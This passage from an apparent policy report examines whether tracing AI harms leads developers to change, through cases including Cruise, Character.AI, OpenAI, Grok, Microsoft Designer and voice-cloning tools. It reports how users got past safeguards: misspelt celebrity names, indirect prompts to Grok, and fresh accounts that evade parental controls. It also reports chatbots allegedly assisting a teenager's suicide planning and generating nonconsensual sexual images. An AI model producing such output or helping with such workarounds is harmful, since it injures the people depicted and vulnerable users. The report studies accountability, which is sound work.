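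The suspension took effect immediately and had no set length (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still run its cars with a human safety driver (Axios, *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023), but a robotaxi is meant to operate without one.

Steve Kramer can ignore the $6 million fine for his fake Biden calls until the government sues him and convinces a jury. Cruise couldn't ignore the DMV, because it needed the agency's permission to operate. The DMV could suspend that permission without suing or collecting any money, and Cruise would have to contest the decision while its cars stood idle.

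Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas and Arizona, where the California DMV has no authority. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that had made the car pull over after the crash. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and in December Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, and $500,000 in a criminal case for submitting a false report. GM was spending roughly $2 billion a year on Cruise at the time, so the three fines together equalled a little over nine hours of that spending.

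GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business on December 10, 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. That explanation is credible because Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable collision or suspension, and Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept growing under the same California regulators.

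The DMV's suspension of Cruise's permits helped make the market more competitive, since Waymo expanded while Cruise's cars were parked. Autoblog (2023) reports that GM had called Cruise a "giant growth opportunity" before the suspension. The DMV clearly caused the halt in driverless service. GM's exit 14 months later probably required both the suspension and the losses, and a company whose cars cost less to run might have waited for its permits and resumed service.

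### Character.AI, OpenAI and the parents who sued

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer that October (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), a press release from the parents' lawyers, says that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son's planning.

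In both cases, saved conversations showed which product the teenager had been using, but the companies and the families disagreed about whose failure had led to the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI later replied in court that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

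The sequence of events shows how little the companies waited for judges:

| Date | Legal or political step | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, its founders and Google | Character.AI announces pop-ups with a crisis line and new limits for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
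| March 2025 | | Character.AI starts offering parents weekly activity reports |
| May 21, 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children from chatbot harms | OpenAI launches parental controls on September 29 |
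| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; two senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle; a judge coordinates 13 suits against OpenAI | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages |

Safeguards that a company announces on the day it is sued must have been in development before then. Character.AI said it had been expanding its safety work for six months before Garcia's suit, so the suit probably affected when the company announced the changes more than whether it made them. The same goes for OpenAI's list of August 26. OpenAI said in that post that it would introduce parental controls soon, and it released them 34 days after the suit.

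Garcia's case overcame its main obstacle in May 2025. Character.AI had argued that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage and let claims about the app's design go forward. She did not find that the app had caused Setzer's death, but after her ruling the company had to expect expensive demands for internal documents and possibly a trial.

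Character.AI's largest change came five months later. Minors made up less than 10% of its users, by the company's own count, so excluding them from its main feature lost it some business without threatening its survival. The company explained the decision by citing news reports and questions from regulators. By then it also faced several lawsuits, the FTC's inquiry, a new state law and a bill introduced the day before. Outsiders can't tell which of these led to the decision, and people inside the company may not know either.

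The settlement came after that decision and so cannot have caused it. In a filing on January 7, 2026, the parties said they had reached an agreement that also covered the founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the deals as agreements "in principle", and the Florida court gave the parties 90 days to finalise Garcia's or reopen the case. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the settlement with the position of the social media companies, which were weeks from trial over similar accusations. Because Character.AI settled, no jury considered whether its chatbot was to blame.

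The coordinated suits against OpenAI include Raine's and one over a murder-suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. The litigation continues and could last for years, which means OpenAI has changed its product under the threat of judgments that may never come.

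Parental controls are a general safeguard, but a fairly weak one. They work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and soon after the launch a Washington Post columnist got round them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Estimating age from a user's behaviour identifies some teenagers whose accounts aren't linked, but it also treats some adults as children.

The economic theory predicts a response here, because the people harmed were the companies' own users and the law lets a bereaved family sue.

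### Grok's pictures of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. In December 2025 it began offering image editing to all users. Someone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Investigators did not need watermarks or classifiers to trace these images to Grok, because it posted them under its own name.

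Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). That was at least 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted in nine days, according to figures quoted by the North Carolina Department of Justice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 sexualised images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls these child sexual abuse material. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted sexualised images whether or not they were illegal, so the number that broke the law could be lower.

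On January 9, 2026, X limited image editing to paying users, but Grok's website continued to produce graphic images for free, according to a timeline from Futurism (2026). Around January 14, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block covered paying users too, but only in places where such images are illegal, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out.

Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, presents the limit to paying users as a response to temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and to other countries' investigations. But Futurism dates the bans to January 11, two days after the limit, so they cannot explain this first restriction, though the threat of them might. The bans could have contributed to the second restriction, as could the investigation that the British regulator Ofcom opened on January 12. Ofcom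 (2026) welcomed the new measures on January 15 but kept its investigation open. Indonesia later lifted its ban, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

### Whether Grok's restrictions held

Nine journalists tested the restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked it to show the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not agreed or was especially vulnerable. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

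| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

If the restrictions had fully covered the chatbot, the second share would have been close to zero, not 67%. The drop from 82% could be chance, since two batches this small would differ by that much about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so the safeguard was feasible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and some of the images may have been legal where the reporters made them.

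Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the flood of images, and American state attorneys general agreed that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number. xAI had therefore curbed the public images but left much of Grok's ability to make them in place for people who asked privately. The attorneys general asked xAI to show that its safeguards were effective and durable, in a joint letter described in the District of Columbia Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

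IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, including some of famous women. Users had learned to describe scenes indirectly, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), and some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. WIRED did not measure how often such attempts failed, so its findings show that users could get around the safeguards, but not how often. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that he had yet to see evidence that the safeguards worked.

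### Many authorities, slow penalties

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. But first it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. On February 3 it concluded that xAI, the developer, was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That left only X, the platform that displayed the pictures, to investigate. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to speed it up. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no findings nine months after the case began.

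Ofcom's update suggests that a regulator can get a company to fix its product without imposing a penalty. Ofcom's staff noticed that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to accounts that had not proved their age. They told X, which fixed the problem immediately. The fault had little to do with Grok and was easy to fix, but finding it took a regulator with the power to demand internal information.

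The European Commission opened its own inquiry on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe's new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect that week, will achieve much unless officials enforce the rules they already have.

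Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the renamed xAI on November 23 under state consumer-protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. It also argues that charging for image editing did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly against "bad actors" and that people who create such material should be prosecuted. That is a fair answer about users who work hard to trick a chatbot, but it is less convincing about a request that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused and that Grok often granted after the user had said the subject objected.

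If Virginia is right that permissiveness was a selling point, bad publicity may have worked as advertising. But the financial threat is real. In May, SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, some of them about Grok. That expense may eventually make the company more cautious, but 11 months after the scandal, no regulator in Britain or the EU had imposed a fine for it.

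### Microsoft's quick fix

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got more than 45 million views. On January 25 the news site 404 Media traced such images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. They got past its filters by misspelling celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without sexual words. Four days later 404 Media reported that Microsoft had closed these loopholes. Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce the explicit images but had strengthened its safeguards.

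No regulator had ordered this, Swift had not sued, and Microsoft paid no penalty. It is the best of the four cases for the view that publicity can be enough, and it is stronger still if an earlier internal report had failed to bring changes. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said he had reported weaknesses in the underlying image model in December 2023 and that the company had told him to delete a public letter about them. Microsoft replied that the techniques he reported did not bypass its filters. In March 2024, Jones took his complaints about Designer to the FTC and the press, and within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had criticised.

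The fix also cost Microsoft very little, since hardly any of its paying customers need sexual pictures of celebrities. The company had plenty of business to protect, Swift could easily afford to sue, and senators introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes within a week of the images spreading. ElevenLabs banned the cloning of politicians' voices after the fake Biden call, which fits the same pattern of a famous victim and a restriction that costs the company almost nothing.

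Microsoft's change was narrow, too. When Jones tested the tool again that March, he could still get violent images and sexualised pictures of women from innocuous prompts. Anyone in the Telegram group could also switch to another company's generator.

### What the cases have in common

Character.AI and OpenAI have separate rows here because their responses differed.

| Case | Pathway | Who could use it | Time from tracing to change | How broad | Did it last? |
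|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Permit suspension | California DMV | 24 days to a nationwide halt | Withdrawal of the whole service | Yes; GM closed the business before driverless rides returned |
| Character.AI | Lawsuits, then inquiries and new laws | Parents, the FTC, states | Same day as the first suit for small changes; a year for the largest | Minors lost open-ended chat | Still in place when Garcia settled |
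| OpenAI | Lawsuits | Bereaved families | 34 days after the Raine suit | General, but only for linked accounts | Extended in January 2026 |
| Grok | Platform laws, national blocks, consumer law | Ofcom, the European Commission, national governments, US states | About two weeks | Public posts much more than private requests | Partly; testers and users kept getting round it |
| Microsoft Designer | None used | Nobody had acted | Four days | A few loopholes | Known tricks stopped working; related faults remained |

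The speed of a change is a poor guide to its value. Character.AI announced its first, small changes on the day Garcia sued, and Microsoft closed a few loopholes in four days. When a change lost a company substantial business, as at Cruise and Character.AI, someone could either stop the product or sue on behalf of a person it had injured. Fines played almost no part in any of these changes.

Grok is hard to explain with a simple version of the economic theory. More authorities pursued it than pursued Cruise, and they could threaten far larger fines, yet it changed less. The main difference was timing. The DMV could stop Cruise's cars before arguing the case, while Ofcom and the Commission have to establish a violation before they can fine anyone. Malaysia and Indonesia could act at once, but losing those markets did not seriously threaten Musk's companies.

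Permits have drawbacks that these cases do not show. If developers needed a permit for each new model, useful products would reach people later, and small companies would struggle with the paperwork. The DMV's power is also hard to copy for a voice generator, because a robotaxi causes harm on streets a state controls, while someone in Ohio can use a website run from anywhere.

Better forensic tools would not have changed most of these outcomes. Cruise owned the car, the teenagers' conversations were on record, and Grok itself published the pictures. Only Microsoft's case required investigation, which reporters did by reading messages in a chat group.

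### How far selected cases can be trusted

These cases show that tracing a harm can lead to change. They are well known because the companies acted, so they can't be used to estimate how often change follows.

The bias can be large. Suppose investigators traced 1,000 harms to developers who update their products constantly, and in 3% of cases the developer would have released a relevant safeguard within the next month anyway. An observer would find 30 quick "responses" even if tracing had no effect, and could present the four most convincing as case studies.

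Of the changes described here, OpenAI's parental controls are the hardest to credit to a traced harm, because the company was already promising them on the day the Raines sued. Internal schedules, which the plaintiffs may obtain before trial, could show whether the suit brought the controls forward. Microsoft's fix is easier to credit to publicity, since reporters described particular tricks that stopped working within four days.

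The change at Cruise is the least likely of these to have been a coincidence. The company had been expanding into new cities that autumn and started driverless rides in Houston ten days after the collision. Nothing suggests that it would have parked its whole fleet in late October if the DMV had let it keep operating.

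## Studies that measure the effect of public naming

No single case can prove what a company would have done if nobody had exposed it. Researchers need to compare the company with similar ones that escaped attention, or compare the same product before and after the publicity. A few tests of AI products come close to this, though each covers only five or six companies. Economists have stronger evidence from workplace safety, pollution and finance, but in those fields a regulator usually backed the publicity.

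### The Gender Shades audit

Some facial-analysis software guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In May 2017, for an audit called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament. Of these photographs, 46% showed darker-skinned people, compared with as little as 5% in other collections. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

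On December 19, 2017, the Gender Shades researchers sent the companies they had tested a version of the paper that named none of them. The names became public on February 9, 2018, when The New York Times reported the results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the 2017 audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
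|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft and Megvii cut their errors on darker-skinned women by about nine-tenths, and IBM by about half. Amazon's software still misclassified nearly a third of these women, but no lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once helped, because each had to worry that the others would fix the problem first. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions.

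### Would the three companies have improved anyway?

The comparison has a large gap because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Kairos's error rate on darker-skinned women was 46% that year, the company later halved it without appearing in the audit, just as IBM did after appearing in it. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that their data cannot show how fast Amazon and Kairos were improving.

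Amazon and Kairos were also not chosen at random, and both had already received public attention. The researchers picked Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. The American Civil Liberties Union had tested and criticised Amazon's product too. If this publicity pushed either company to improve, the comparison understates the effect of naming.

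Software of this kind was improving in general, and the gains would show up mostly among darker-skinned women, because the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men. But Amazon had money and engineers comparable to Microsoft's, and its error rate in 2018 was still close to Megvii's and IBM's in 2017. The audit probably did lead companies to fix their products sooner, although five companies are too few to say how much sooner.

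IBM's timing suggests that publicity was not its only reason for acting. It released its new version 66 days after the private warning and only two weeks after the newspaper story. A company would struggle to retrain and test a commercial product in two weeks, so IBM had probably started earlier. It may have been planning the update already, or acted because the researchers had told it that publication was coming. Microsoft and Megvii took just over six months from the warning and released their updates a day apart.

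The people the software misclassified may have had no dealings with Microsoft, but the businesses that paid for it also wanted accurate results, and the fix made it more accurate for them. A fraudster who buys a voice clone, by contrast, doesn't want safeguards. The audit is therefore good evidence that exposure can speed up a repair that customers would welcome, but much weaker evidence that it can make a company turn customers away.

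The repairs did not end racial disparities across facial recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. To improve its own data, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

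IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Without an independent retest, outsiders would have believed that IBM had almost caught up with Microsoft.

Much larger changes came in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States. IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. The original audit had covered IBM and Microsoft but not Amazon, yet all three acted in the same month, so the protests explain the timing better than the audit does. Campaigners had, however, been using the audit's findings to press for restrictions since 2018.

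### Three tests of voice-cloning tools

Voice cloning is a harder test of public naming, because safeguards protect strangers and can drive away the company's customers. In May 2024, four months after the fake Biden call, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to clone eight politicians' voices with six popular tools. Its researchers asked each tool for five false statements for each politician, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats. Of the 240 attempts, 193 (80%) produced a convincing fake.

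ElevenLabs was the only one of the six companies that investigators had publicly tied to the Biden call. It was also the only one that reliably blocked anyone's voice:

| Tool | Convincing fakes | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, five American and British politicians | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs, three European Union politicians | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
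| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The 25 blocked attempts involve only five voices, so they are much weaker evidence than 25 separate tests would be. And if exactly one of the six companies had a working block, there was a one-in-six chance that it would be ElevenLabs even if the publicity had no effect. The order of events is stronger evidence, since ElevenLabs introduced its "no-go voices" policy after the robocall. Unlike the other five, ElevenLabs had also signed the technology industry's accord against deceptive election content in February 2024, though the robocall may have been a reason for it to sign.

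Written rules made little difference. Veed banned both cloning people without their consent and making content meant to influence elections, but its tool still produced 27 convincing fakes. The other 13 attempts failed because the imitations were poor, not because safeguards blocked them.

The center campaigns for stricter rules, and its own researchers judged whether each clip could fool people. Two researchers had to agree, but they knew every clip was fake, and ordinary listeners might have been harder or easier to convince. This matters less for the contrast between ElevenLabs and the others, because recording a block doesn't require judging whether a clip is convincing.

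The block could be bypassed even for the people it covered. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that the site's journalists found a way to make ElevenLabs' software clone the voices of Biden and Taylor Swift. The center's researchers describe working around the restrictions of three other tools, but not ElevenLabs' block. Their results show that the block stopped straightforward attempts, which is consistent with it failing against someone looking for a weakness.

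### A narrow fix for the publicised harm

These results fit the idea that naming a company leads it to fix the publicised harm and little else. The robocall imitated an American president, and four months later ElevenLabs was blocking imitations of leading American and British politicians. It was not blocking imitations of Emmanuel Macron or Ursula von der Leyen, though elections to the European Parliament were only weeks away. When a voice was not blocked, ElevenLabs was about as easy to misuse as its competitors, producing convincing fakes in 14 of 15 attempts.

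In March 2025, fourteen months after the robocall, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs was one of the four. It asked customers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice but had no technical check that this was true, so someone with a recording of a private individual could still clone that person's voice without consent.

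Descript, Invideo AI and Veed had faced no comparable scandal, but by the time of the center's 2024 test they had adopted a broader safeguard, which required a recording of a specific statement before cloning a voice. The center's researchers got past this check with help from tools that lacked it, and the three companies' software produced convincing fakes in 99 of 120 attempts. Companies will evidently sometimes add a consent check without being publicly named, and naming ElevenLabs was not enough to make it add one.

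The center's report itself named all six companies, so it allows a second, rougher comparison. PlayHT and Speechify did worst in May 2024, producing a convincing fake every time. Ten months later, both were among the four companies that Consumer Reports criticised, and still relied on users ticking a box. The two organisations tested different things, so either company could have started blocking fakes of politicians in the meantime, but neither had added the safeguard that would protect ordinary people.

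The companies could also easily avoid the issue. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024) reports that ElevenLabs, when asked about the 2024 results, said it recognised "there is further work to be done" and hoped competitors would enable similar features. The other five companies did not reply before publication. A company faces less pressure from a report that ties it to researchers' experiments than from one that ties it to a real call to thousands of voters.

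A fairer test would repeat the same attempts on the same tools every few months, using private voices as well as famous ones. Researchers could then see whether a company's safeguards improved after publicity about its own product, after publicity about a rival's, or at the same rate as other companies' safeguards.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best study of public naming concerns workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of American workplaces each year. In May 2009 OSHA's regional offices adopted a common rule that they would send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

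*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that only the first gets a press release. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. If safety later improved more around workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff, the press releases were the likely cause.

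Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) examines how a press release about one workplace affected others in the same industry within five kilometres. The press release reduced violations there by 73%, from about 2.3 per workplace to about 0.6. Serious accidents also became less common, so employers had not just become better at hiding violations from inspectors. The paper compares this with the 48% drop in violations that typically follows a direct OSHA inspection.

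Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), reported the same 73% reduction at nearby workplaces but put the number of inspections at 40 or more. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how it is calculated, but even 40 inspections is a large effect for one press release.

The study measures how the neighbours of a publicised employer behave, which suggests another way to look for an effect in AI: checking whether a publicised company's competitors change. ElevenLabs' competitors could see what happened to it after the Biden call. If that publicity had affected them as it affected the employers in the OSHA study, several should have had working blocks by May 2024. None of the other five tools in the center's test reliably blocked anyone.

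### The inspector behind the press release

The main reason to doubt that the result carries over to AI is that OSHA can inspect a workplace and fine its owner. Johnson's design separates the effect of the press release from the effect of the fine, since employers on both sides of the cutoff had been inspected and fined. But it cannot separate the effect of publicity from the threat of enforcement, because a manager who read that OSHA had fined a nearby factory also learned that inspectors were active in the area, what they were looking for and how much a violation could cost.

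After Pindrop matched the Biden recording to ElevenLabs, managers of other voice companies could expect questions from journalists if someone misused their software in the same way, but no agency was going to check whether they verified consent.

Johnson found that the press releases led to detectable improvements only where unions were strong, measured by state labour laws and local union membership. OSHA had the same powers where unions were weak, so fear of inspectors does not fully explain the improvements. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

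The two explanations may be connected, because an employee's complaint can trigger an OSHA inspection and workers with a union behind them may be more willing to complain. Under either explanation, the news reached people who could put pressure on the employer through strikes, pay demands or inspections. A family that loses its savings to a voice-cloning scam can't use any of these against the developer.

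Research on pollution compares exposure with and without a penalty more directly. Johnson's draft cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that when an Environmental Protection Agency inspection led to a fine, violations fell substantially across the state. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other companies. This is what one would expect if companies watch for penalties, but it does not isolate the effect of publicity, because inspections without a fine may have attracted less attention.

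In a similar case, injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings, according to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. Investors and miners could use those records, and the government already inspected the mines. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a regulator announcing that it had just penalised a developer, which is very different from a detection company publishing a blog post.

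### What investors punish

Researchers can use share prices to measure the reputational penalty in money. In an event study, they use the rest of the stock market to predict how a company's shares would have moved without the news. They treat the difference between this prediction and the actual movement as the effect of the news. Subtracting the fines, damages and clean-up costs the company has to pay leaves roughly the value of the trust it lost.

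Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that had broken environmental laws. The companies lost significant value, but the loss was about equal to their legal penalties. Investors cared about the pollution because the law made the companies pay for it, and damaged trust accounted for very little of the loss.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by Armour, Mayer and Polo, shows the contrast between customers and strangers most clearly. It studied penalties against British financial firms and found that when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, damage to its reputation reduced its value by nearly nine times the fine, on top of the fine itself. It found no such loss when the firm had harmed third parties.

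Economic theory predicts this, but there are exceptions. Johnson's draft cites evidence that BP's sales and profit margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which killed 11 workers. Drivers who had suffered no harm bought their petrol elsewhere. But the spill was one of the most heavily covered industrial disasters in history, and drivers could easily switch brands.

The environmental and British studies both examined companies that a public authority had accused or punished. They can show how much reputational loss adds to a legal penalty, but they provide less evidence about the effects of exposure when no authority acts.

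### Share prices after AI incidents

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that share prices fell on average. The falls were larger for small companies and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures caused the largest falls, followed by safety failures, privacy failures and unfair treatment.

That ranking fits the other research fairly well, because an inaccurate product immediately disappoints the people paying for it. But the categories don't cleanly separate harm to customers from harm to other people. A leak of personal data or an unfair loan decision can harm a customer, and an inaccurate driving system can kill a pedestrian. A service failure is also usually the company's own mistake, so the study provides little evidence about cases where a criminal uses a tool that works perfectly.

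*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect, an average short-term loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covers only five American companies. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would give the same average. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without, but financial trouble may have made incidents more likely, rather than incidents causing the trouble.

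Conventional event-study methods suggested that companies listed in America lost a median of $123 million per cyberattack, and the effect appeared highly statistically significant. After researchers corrected for statistical biases, the overall effect was no longer significant. Studies of AI incidents use smaller samples and could have the same weakness.

Companies may also be able to soften the market's reaction without making anything safer, for example by putting a general warning in an annual report. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

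Event studies also miss many of the developers in the best-known AI cases, because those companies were not publicly traded. This was true of ElevenLabs when Pindrop identified its software, and of Character.AI and OpenAI when bereaved parents sued them. They had no public share price that could fall when the news came out, and investors had no publicly traded shares to sell in protest.

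## Legal routes from a traced harm to the developer

A private company has no public share price that bad news could lower, but it can still lose a lawsuit or be fined. Suppose a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and takes $20,000 from his grandparents, and investigators prove which company's software made the clone. The grandparents would then know whom to sue, but in both America and Europe they would have trouble finding a law that makes a developer liable for a fraud committed with its software. Someone physically injured by an AI system has a better chance of holding the developer liable.

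### Negligence

Anyone can sue a company whose carelessness has harmed them. To win a negligence claim in an American court, the grandparents would have to prove four things:

1. The developer had a legal duty to protect people like them from this kind of harm.
2. It breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would.
3. The breach caused their loss.
4. The loss is one that courts compensate.

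Tracing the clone helps to prove causation, but the grandparents must also show that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the fraud. The developer can reply that the fraudster would have switched to another company's tool.

A claim may fail because of the type of loss, before a court considers the developer's safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that the general duty of care covers injuries to people and damage to property, while duties to prevent other losses are more limited. American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses, partly because such losses can spread to an almost unlimited number of people. A patient injured when an AI agent shuts down a hospital's equipment would not face this obstacle.

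If the claim survived, the grandparents might find it easier to prove a breach. Several voice companies were already asking for recorded consent in 2024, so a jury could conclude that a competitor that used only a tick-box had done too little. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs, which discourages companies from reporting incidents, can also discourage them from investigating their risks.

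The developer can also argue that a criminal caused the loss. Lawyers call this an intervening cause, and in most modern cases it protects a company only if the crime was unforeseeable. A voice company whose own rules forbid fraud could hardly say that it never expected any. But judges sometimes refuse to hold a company liable even for foreseeable crimes because they think it would be unfair or bad for society. Some have protected gun makers this way, though results differ by state. Congress gave gun makers further protection in 2005. AI developers have no equivalent, so the same voice-clone claim could succeed in one state and fail in another.

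Suing the developer for helping the fraudster would be harder still. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services. The companies had treated the group like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, but a voice company could make a similar argument about a customer it had never noticed.

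Even people who prove that the developer was at fault may get little or nothing, because juries divide the fault. Haykel lists five places (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia) where people who are even 1% at fault for their own loss get nothing. Another 33 states bar them from recovering money once their share reaches 50% or 51%. A developer could argue that the grandparents should have phoned their grandson before sending money.

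How much the developer owes also depends on the fraudster's share of the fault. Suppose a jury assigned 90% of the fault to the fraudster and 10% to the developer. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the developer would owe $2,000, and the grandparents would have to find the fraudster to collect the rest. In a state that lets victims collect the full sum from any wrongdoer, the developer could owe $20,000.

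### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the injured person must show that a defect caused the harm, but in some states doesn't have to prove carelessness. The usual claim against an AI developer would be that the design was defective. Many courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which involves much of the same argument as whether the developer took reasonable care. For a voice generator, the alternative would be one that checks whether the person whose voice is copied has consented.

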